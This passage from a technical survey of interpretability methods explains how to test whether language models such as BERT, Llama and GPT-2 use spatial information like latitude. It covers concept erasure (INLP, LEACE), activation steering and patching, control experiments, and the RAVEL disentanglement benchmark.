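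This comparison has a drawback for research on geography. Only components at the token where the model makes its prediction have a direct effect. A latitude direction at "Tower" can influence the word after "of" only through attention, so its direct effect is zero. To check whether the model compensates for ablating this direction, an experimenter would have to fit new latitude probes to later layers and tokens and see whether the information had returned.

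### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Redundancy is a reason to remove a whole variable rather than a single neuron. Projecting out one probe's direction is seldom enough to do this. In the four-city example, removing $s$ would leave the country code, from which a new probe could estimate latitude rather well.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove linear information about a property from a model's activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what remained. They stopped when a classifier was at most about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common label, then tested whether the model could still do its task.

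Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, just before the word prediction. BERT predicts words from the text on both sides. In the first experiment the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94 per cent. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
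|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict the damage. Removing dependency, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, caused the largest drop. The rank correlation across all six properties was close to zero (p = 0.871), though six are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The drop was also consistently larger for properties that had more directions removed, from 22 up to 738, so Elazar and colleagues caution that the table cannot rank the properties by importance.

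The result for phrase boundaries is the most convincing. A probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them from BERT did not reduce its accuracy when it could see the word to be predicted. They were of slight use when Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training. Accuracy then fell from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 without phrase starts and 56.2 without phrase ends, slightly below the random controls.

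They also removed coarse parts of speech from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When the word was visible and the removal was in any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing a property from one layer does not keep it out of later layers. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may recover the property from nonlinear traces.

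### How reliable the removal is

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments. Removing dependency labels with INLP reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.7 per cent, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.7 per cent. For fine parts of speech, accuracy was 14.6 per cent after targeted removal and 4.9 per cent after random removal. INLP needed 779 projections for dependency labels and 765 for fine parts of speech. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so both the targeted and the random removals left almost nothing of the original activations. Targeted removal reduced accuracy more than random removal only for coarse parts of speech.

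They then tried mean projection, which removes, for each label, the direction from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. This took 41 directions for dependencies, 45 for fine parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones. Accuracy fell to 79.5, 65.4 and 86.9 per cent respectively, while removing the same number of random directions barely changed it. BERT does seem to use this information, but much less than the first experiment suggested. The main conclusion of amnesic probing still holds with the better method, at least for these three properties, since coarse part of speech was the easiest to decode but removing it lowered accuracy the least.

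The other method they tested, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), provably removes everything a linear probe can use while changing the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the usual training losses exactly when every class has the same average activation. When a least-squares probe predicts a numerical variable like latitude, the corresponding condition is that the variable has zero covariance with every entry of the activation vector.

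For one numerical variable, the general formula reduces to something fairly simple. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation vector, $\mathbf{v}$ the vector of covariances between each entry and latitude, and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights of an ordinary least-squares probe for latitude. Then

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}}\,\mathbf{v}$$

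The numerator is the probe's estimate of how far north of average the place is. LEACE subtracts that amount along $\mathbf{v}$, the direction in which activations vary with latitude. Ordinary projection subtracts along $\mathbf{w}$, which leaves some covariance with latitude unless $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are parallel, so INLP has to repeat the projection. Erasing both latitude and longitude with LEACE removes at most two dimensions.

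*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech with both INLP and LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the information, with INLP having its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

Because LEACE does so little other damage, it can be applied at every layer in turn, which stops later layers from rebuilding a linear copy of the erased information and passing it on. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA 7B this way, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that uses only token frequencies. Relying on the older method alone would have greatly overestimated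 how much LLaMA depends on part-of-speech information.

LEACE removes whatever correlates linearly with latitude, whether or not the model uses it. In the four-city example, it would make the country model misclassify Tromsø and Palermo, even though that model never used latitude. It also leaves nonlinear information about latitude in place. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that guarding a variable across a whole dataset differs from guarding it within each group relevant to the task. For example, activations could have zero covariance with latitude worldwide because a positive covariance in Europe cancels a negative one in Africa. A probe fitted only to European cities would still predict their latitudes.

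### Measuring the removal and the output separately

An experimenter therefore needs to check the removal before interpreting its effect on the output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two scores for this. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention removed the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserved other properties. Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" for something else. Both scores come from validation probes, which researchers train separately from the probes that guided the removal.

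*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) goes further by separately measuring what a subspace holds, what remains after its removal, and what happens to the output. It studies timers rather than places. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four, then tested how well ten models encode the number of sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. For each timer, they found the plane through its three average activations.

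A decoder trained only on the coordinates within a plane measures how much information that plane holds. For the language timer, the decoder's accuracy was 44 percentage points above chance with the language plane and 17 points above chance with the topic plane. Retraining the decoder after projecting a plane out measures how much information remains. Removing the language plane cut accuracy on the language timer from 89.7 to 42.6 per cent, where chance is 33.3. Removing the topic plane cut it only to 88.8 per cent, so almost all the information that plane held about the language timer was also present in the rest of the activations.

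To test the effect on the models' output, Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language timer from one value to another. The decoder gave the intended value after 94.2 per cent of such shifts along the plane. But the tested shift, from 1 to 2, had no consistent effect on whether the models favoured an English or a German continuation, compared with an equally large shift of the topic timer. Because this test did not delete the language timer, it leaves open whether the models need it.

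The same design would suit a test of latitude, with the output measured after removal. Four results are possible:

| Retrained probe after removal | Spatial output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Fails | The task needs this information, if random removal of the same size does much less damage |
| At chance | Unchanged | The task does not need linear latitude information at this point, or later layers recover it |
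| Above chance | Unchanged | No verdict, since the model may be using what remains |
| Above chance | Fails | The task needs the part that is gone, or the removal caused other damage |

In the second case, new probes on the later layers, like those of Elazar and colleagues, would show whether latitude was decodable again. If it was, the experimenter could remove it at every layer.

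## Steering as a test of sufficiency

Steering changes the value that a neuron or direction encodes. If an experimenter replaces Rome's latitude inside the model with Tromsø's, and the model then describes January in Rome as Arctic, the latitude direction was sufficient to change that answer. The experimenter would still need to rule out that the answer changed because the edit damaged the model, or because it affected the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

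### Defining sufficiency

As in the definition of necessity, $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when the experimenter holds component $A$ at $a$. Let $a_v$ be an activation that encodes the value $v$ of a spatial variable, and $y_x(v)$ the answer that would be right for prompt $x$ if the variable had that value. $A$ is sufficient for a task to the extent that

$$M_A(x, a_v) = y_x(v)$$

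across many prompts and many values. The prompt stays the same, and the later layers run as usual on the changed activation.

Influence is weaker than sufficiency and requires only that $M_A(x,a_v)$ differs from $M(x)$, the output without the edit. Suppose the prompt asks for Rome's latitude in whole degrees and the experimenter writes in 70. If the model answers 70, that supports sufficiency. If it answers 12 or changes the subject, that shows only influence. Questions with many possible answers make better tests because they can separate these cases. If the only possible answers are "mild" and "cold", any change from "mild" has to be a change to "cold", so the test can't distinguish sufficiency from influence.

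### Writing in a value

An experimenter can steer a single neuron by pinning its activation at a constant, $h(x) \to c$. The latitude neuron in the earlier ablation example had an activation of 3.4 for Oslo and 2.8 for Cairo. If that neuron is sufficient, pinning it at 3.4 during a question about Cairo should make the model answer as if Cairo were as far north as Oslo.

For a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, there are three common edits:

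$$\text{addition: } \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u} \qquad \text{setting: } \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (t - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

$$\text{patching: } \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}\cdot\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Addition moves every place by the same amount $\alpha$, so Oslo stays north of Cairo. Setting gives every place the same projection $t$. Patching also sets the projection, but takes the target from an activation $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$ that the model computed on another prompt. An experimenter can instead patch the whole vector by replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$.

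Take the activation $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and direction $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the ablation example, where the projection was 2.0. To set it to −2.0, the experimenter subtracts $4\,\mathbf{u}$:

$$(2, 1) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1) - (2.4, 3.2) = (-0.4, -2.2)$$

The edit's effect on the model's output depends on which directions the later layers read. For a layer that reads along $(1, 0)$, the input falls from 2 to −0.4. For a layer that reads along $(0.8, -0.6)$, the input was $0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$ before the edit and is still $0.8 \times (-0.4) - 0.6 \times (-2.2) = 1.0$ after it. If every later layer reads only along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, the edit changes the probe's output but not the model's. A probe can therefore decode information from a direction that no later layer reads.

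Because of superposition, the layer that reads along $(1, 0)$ may serve another purpose, such as detecting whether a city is a port, and still register 60 per cent of any change along $\mathbf{u}$.

### Keeping the value normal

Suppose the projections of real places onto $\mathbf{u}$ run from −3 to 3. Adding $20\,\mathbf{u}$ to Rome's activation produces a projection that no real place has, which can distort the computation in later layers, just as an abnormal replacement value can in ablation.

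Patching keeps the value within its normal range because the model computed it on a real prompt. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations. When adding a vector, the experimenter has to set a limit. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, limited $\alpha$ to the range observed in their training examples. Even this can overshoot, since adding the largest observed value to a place that is already far north puts it farther north than all the others.

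*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. This can happen even when the value is normal on its own. For example, if an experimenter patches only Tromsø's latitude into the activation for Rome, the rest of the activation still encodes Italy. Patching the whole vector avoids the conflict within that vector, but the other tokens still belong to a prompt about Rome.

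### Layer, token and strength

Steering can fail because the edit is in the wrong place. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", changing the latitude at "Tower" is too late if attention has already copied the relevant information to "of". If the edit comes too early, later feed-forward layers may add the tower's true location back.

Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 questions such as "What is the latitude of Küsnacht?" and searched for the layers and tokens where steering worked best. They ran this search on one numeric property and used the best setting for all the others. It covered five layers, centred about 30 per cent of the way through the model, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. They edited several layers to counteract self-repair. Editing up to 20 activation vectors makes success more likely but gives less evidence about any one component. If the edit fails for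 another property, the reason may be that a different setting works best for that property.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, measured how the effect of patching varies by layer and token. They ran Gemma 2 2B on sentences saying that a British town is "located near the city of", then inserted the feed-forward outputs into runs on the same sentences with "near" replaced by a distance, such as "two hundred miles from". They used 249 towns and 20 distances, and patched five layers at a time. The patch made the predicted next words more like those for "near". The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the last word of the number ("hundred"), and weaker at "miles" and "from". It tended to be stronger for longer distances, except for "a hundred" and "a thousand miles".

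De Sabbata and colleagues suspect that the patch works by disrupting the number. If so, the result shows influence but does not establish sufficiency. A model that has lost the distance might default to a nearby city, which it would also name after "near". The patch also replaces only part of the distance phrase, because "near" is one token and a distance is several. A useful control would be to patch in "thirty miles" and check whether the predictions then match those for thirty miles. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results, which appear in an extended abstract, preliminary.

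### Measuring the outcome

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component adds to the logits and a partial effect remains visible. Probabilities distort such effects, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Counting changed answers is cruder still, because a component that provides half the logit change needed to switch the answer may score zero, while one that provides the last small part is credited with the whole switch.

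The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.002, and a patch meant to produce "Paris" damages the computation so badly that both fall to 0.001. The logit difference has moved 6.1 towards "Paris", although "Paris" is half as likely as before. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

In free text the model can give any value, so this is the most direct check of whether the output matches the value the experimenter wrote into the activations. But it can miss small changes. When Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B for Karl Popper's year of birth and steered along the second direction they had found, no negative dose changed the answer from 1902. The logits may have shifted without making another year the top answer.

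### Graded doses

A single changed answer is weak evidence, because damaging the model can also change its answer. Damage is a less likely explanation when a series of edits shifts the answer in the expected order. Suppose an experimenter edits the model's activations to encode five increasing latitudes, and the model reports five different ones. If the edits only scrambled the answer, the reported latitudes would have a 1 in 120 chance of being in the right order.

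Heinzerling and Inui tested this with 80 doses along each direction. They measured the result by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the reported number always rises with the dose and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Along the best of Popper's six directions, his reported birth year rose from 1880 at the most negative dose to 1902 with no edit, 1964 at half the maximum dose and 2012 at the maximum. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the direction that best predicted birth years, which also produced answers such as 1619.

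Averaged over 100 people or places, the correlation was 0.84 for year of birth, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to decode ($R^2 = 0.43$, against at least 0.79 for the rest), yet it responded to steering much more consistently than longitude. Longitude is at a disadvantage because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, but decodability was still a poor predictor of how well a direction could steer the output.

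Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the answers. The unedited model's answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, was 40,000. The first positive dose raised it to 10 million, and larger doses raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, familiar figures for China and the world. The correlation was 0.98. Steering along this direction makes the number larger but doesn't set it to a chosen value. To show sufficiency for latitude, an experimenter would want to plot the reported latitude against the latitude written in, and find a slope close to one.

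### When ablation and steering disagree

Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which prompt receives the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study "clean" and the contrasting prompt "corrupted". Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

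Ablation and steering can give opposite results. Neurons A and B from the redundancy example both have an activation of 1 for Oslo and 0 for Rome, and the behaviour under study is the answer "cold".

| Rule for answering "cold" | Rome's value of A patched into Oslo | Oslo's value of A patched into Rome |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is on | Stays "cold", so A is not necessary | Becomes "cold", so A is sufficient |
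| A and B are both on | Becomes "mild", so A is necessary | Stays "mild", so A is not sufficient |

Steering can succeed even when ablation leaves the output intact. We would expect this if the model keeps a second copy of the latitude. If ablation breaks the output but steering fails, the output probably depends on latitude together with something else, such as altitude or distance from the sea.

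A late component can also be sufficient without being related to space. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Similarly, patching in the last layer's activation at "of" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower will produce "Paris", because that activation already contains the answer.

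The choice of prompts matters because patching can detect only what differs between them. Patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark, city, country, language and latitude. Patching between Milan and Palermo changes latitude by about seven degrees but keeps the country fixed. This rules out country, the most obvious alternative explanation, though it doesn't isolate latitude completely.

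### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a direction can produce exactly the intended output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden activations and combines them into an output $y$:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

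Here $x$ represents latitude in tens of degrees. The first unit, $h_1$, encodes latitude but is disconnected from the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries latitude to the output.

Now patch from a place with $x = 5$ to a place with $x = 1$ along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,\mathbf{v} = (2, 2, 0)$:

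$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1) \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is 5, as if the network had received the other place, but $h_3$ is still 1. The patch worked because the difference in $h_1$ switched on $h_2$.

Ablation doesn't reveal the problem, because projecting $\mathbf{v}$ out of $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $-x + x = 0$ for every input. The direction therefore appears both necessary and sufficient, although the intact network passes latitude to the output only through $h_3$.

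Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, with the same kind of Mary and John sentences that Li and Janson used. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They applied it to the feed-forward activations of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the preference is gone, and a negative figure means it grew.

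| Patch | Feed-forward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

In the feed-forward layer, the disconnected part of the direction is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. It can't affect anything by itself, yet removing it destroyed most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part as the part that three important attention heads ignore, and removing it made little difference. They conclude that the residual stream is a safer place for such experiments.

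Applied to geography, the method also produced directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed or the layer's whole activation vector was patched. An experimenter who had seen only the successful patch could easily have concluded that the layer stores the tower's location.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the activations a network produces on real inputs needn't be perpendicular to the directions its next weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

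Wu and colleagues try to show this with the toy network. The direction of $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal, is $(0, 0, 1)$. It splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 to 1 along the full direction gives 5, but they calculate that patching along the remainder alone gives only 1.8. The test that Makelov and colleagues used would therefore count the genuine direction as illusory.

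The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, and write that this would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, it removes it. Rescaled, the remainder is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \times \tfrac{(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}} = (1,\, 1.6,\, 1.8) \qquad y = 2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$$

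Even with rescaling, the toy network is too small to show whether the test works, because rescaling makes the suspect direction pass too. The network has one output, so only one hidden direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part from either vector leaves that direction.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The 46.7 per cent effect in GPT-2 changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a few components of that strength would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each Eiffel Tower direction came from a single pair of facts. Training on one pair can produce a direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer, and there is no reason to expect that direction to work for a third landmark. Anyone who trains a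 steering direction for geography should test it on places not used in the training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If we rotate the axes of the toy network's hidden layer, the suspect direction becomes a unit that carries $x$ to the output, while another unit cancels a second copy of $x$. Wu and colleagues accept both descriptions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for the toy network but doubt that real models contain so many exact cancellations. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions can exist regardless of what the layer has learned. I think this is the more important result for deciding whether a model normally uses latitude.

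### Comparing a direction with the whole vector

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) checks learned directions without settling that dispute. It compares their effect against that of patching the whole activation vector at the same place. Whole-vector patching involves no training, so it can transfer only what the model computed there.

They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, the two activation vectors differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the three perpendicular directions contribute as follows:

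| Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +4 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −4 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +4 |
| Whole vector | +4 |

The first two always cancel in the intact network, and patching along only one of them breaks the cancellation. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the rest of the vector pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates latitude more cleanly.

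DAS often produces such an excess because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Llama-3.2-3B to change the language associated with a city. On all 100 test pairs, patching along this direction had a larger effect than replacing the entire prompt. They patched the final vector before the output, where patching the whole vector is equivalent to replacing the prompt. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt, rather than exceed it, removed most of the excess. Inside the network, DAS directions trained with the usual objective had effects even at some places where patching the whole vector had no significant effect.

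The reference effect from patching a single token can be too low when the information is spread over several tokens. In one example, two words in a film review express its sentiment, and patching either one alone moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A place name split into several tokens could behave the same way, so the experimenter should also patch all of its tokens together.

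*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. For latitude, the control could be an equally large patch along a direction that encodes the length of the city's name. If this changes the model's January forecast for Rome as often as the latitude patch does, the forecast is sensitive to edits of that size, and the latitude result is much weaker evidence that the model uses latitude.

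## Whether the effect is specific to space

A neuron can pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency even if it has nothing to do with space. Suppose a neuron in the last layer only raises the logit of the word "left". If an experimenter ablates it, the model stops answering "left" when asked where the cup is, so the neuron is necessary. If the experimenter sets it to a high value when the cup is on the right, the model answers "left", so the neuron is sufficient. But the neuron would also promote "left" after "By the time we arrived, the guests had already", where the word means "departed".

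An intervention is specific if it changes spatial output and leaves other output as it was. In the notation used for sufficiency,

$$M_A(x, a_v) = y_x(v) \text{ on spatial prompts} \qquad M_A(x, a_v) = M(x) \text{ on all others}$$

No real intervention meets the second condition exactly, so experimenters compare the sizes of the two effects. They have to rule out the possibility that the intervention produces its effect by damaging the model in general, promoting a particular word, or changing an attribute that correlates with location, such as country or language.

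### General damage

Even if ablating a supposed latitude neuron makes a model's answers about climate worse, ablating any other neuron might make them just as bad. The basic control is to repeat the experiment with randomly chosen neurons or, when steering along a direction, with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) has a clear example of an intervention that passes a random-vector control. Steering a small Qwen model from English to Chinese made its output almost entirely Chinese, with a ratio of 0.994. Random vectors of equal length produced a ratio of 0.027.

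The gap between targeted and random steering can be much smaller. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), models scored 65.87 on maths problems in 12 languages when steered with vectors for the problem's language, and about 3.4 points lower (62.43) when steered with random vectors of the same length.

A single random vector is a weak control because it may have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from "social" events in stories, and at one strength its random direction made them 7.8 percentage points less common. Steering towards social events made them 33.9 points more common than the random direction did, but a smaller difference might have been due to the choice of random vector. It is therefore better to use many random vectors and report the spread of their effects.

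Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model to different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore added two further controls. One used vectors built from the same examples as the real steering vectors, but with shuffled labels. The other used random vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. This second control is especially useful because it holds general damage roughly constant. The real vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all the controls stayed near zero.

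Even so, a random vector probably doesn't encode anything, so vectors that do may be a harder test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and add to make the model perform it. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector's effect was 0.544, which was larger than a random vector's 0.175 but smaller than the effects of three structured comparison directions, which ranged from 0.612 to 0.665. The Qwen result would have looked specific if the random vector had been the only comparison.

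Experimenters should also measure the damage on non-spatial tasks directly. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 percentage points. The intervention has to stay on during this measurement. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering ruined performance on entailment problems when applied to every input, but had no side effects when applied only to contradiction problems. The lack of side effects is little evidence of specificity, because the vector was switched off for all other inputs.

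### Promotion of a word

The "left" neuron would pass most of these controls. Changing random neurons wouldn't make the model say "left", and changing this one would barely affect the loss on ordinary text. To rule out word promotion, the experimenter needs questions whose answer depends on the location but is a different word. For example, if the model represents the cup as left of the plate, it should complete "To get from the cup to the plate, move your hand to the" with "right". A neuron that only promotes "left" would make that answer less likely. Paraphrases and translations also help, because a neuron that only promotes the English word shouldn't make the model produce the Spanish "izquierda".

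Experimenters can also swap the answer labels, first telling the model to answer "A" for left and "B" for right, then reversing the letters. If steering changes the relation itself, its effect on the letters should reverse after the swap. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* made such a swap with its own tasks. The unedited models followed the new code, but the steering effect did not reverse. This counts against the idea that the vector set an abstract variable that the model then translated into the right label, but it does not show what the vector did instead.

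In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that a feature that responds to wording can easily be mistaken for one that represents reasoning. They studied sparse autoencoder features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, such as "wait" or "but", and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features. For the rest, they had a language model write other non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, and no feature passed all the tests.

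They also offer a theoretical reason, which a small example can illustrate. Training an autoencoder of the type they analyse penalises every active component, and the optimum is to shrink each component by a fixed amount, say 0.2, and set any that would fall below zero to zero. Suppose a recurring word contributes one component of size 1, while the varied content around it contributes 100 components of size 0.1. The two parts have the same total length, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. The autoencoder keeps the word at 0.8 and removes all the content. By the same reasoning, a feature found by comparing texts about northern and southern places might detect "snow" or "fjord" rather than latitude.

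This matters for steering because earlier studies reported that steering supposed reasoning features made models reason longer and more confidently. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and so change the style of what follows, even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning. In their own small steering study, benchmark scores hardly changed. Steering can therefore produce more text that looks like reasoning, or like geography, by changing only the wording.

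### Correlated attributes and the RAVEL benchmark

A city's location correlates with its country, language, time zone and climate. If an edit meant to move Paris to Japan also makes the model output that Parisians speak Japanese, it has changed more than the location. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure such unintended changes. It includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

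The test is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The model processes a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces one feature of the activation at "Paris" with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. A feature can be a set of activations or a subspace (a set of directions) of the residual stream. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

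The benchmark scores these separately. For a target attribute $A$,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ is the source city's})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer about } B \text{ is still the original city's})$$

In the example, Tokyo is the source city and Paris is the original city. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso. An intervention that does nothing gets nearly 0 on Cause and nearly 100 on Iso, so a Disentangle score of about 50 is no better than the score for doing nothing.

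Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on 800 cities that it knew well. DAS, which here trains a subspace instead of a single direction, was among the better methods. They also tried a multi-task version, MDAS, whose training objective rewards sparing the other attributes as well as changing the target. These are the percentages for cities that neither method saw in training:

| Attribute changed | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
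|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

Ordinary DAS changed the latitude successfully 63.2 per cent of the time but preserved other attributes only about half the time. MDAS preserved them far more often but changed the latitude in fewer than half of cases. With new prompts about cities from its training data, MDAS did somewhat better, at 57.0 per cent for latitude and 62.0 for longitude. A sparse autoencoder scored 92.1 on Iso for latitude, but only because its interventions had so little effect, as its Cause score of 17.4 shows.

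No supervised method cleanly separated certain pairs of attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. The Iso score can hide this because it is an average over the five other attributes. For latitude, MDAS has an Iso score 8.6 points short of 100. If the whole shortfall came from longitude, the intervention would spoil 43 per cent of the answers about longitude and none of the answers about the other four attributes.

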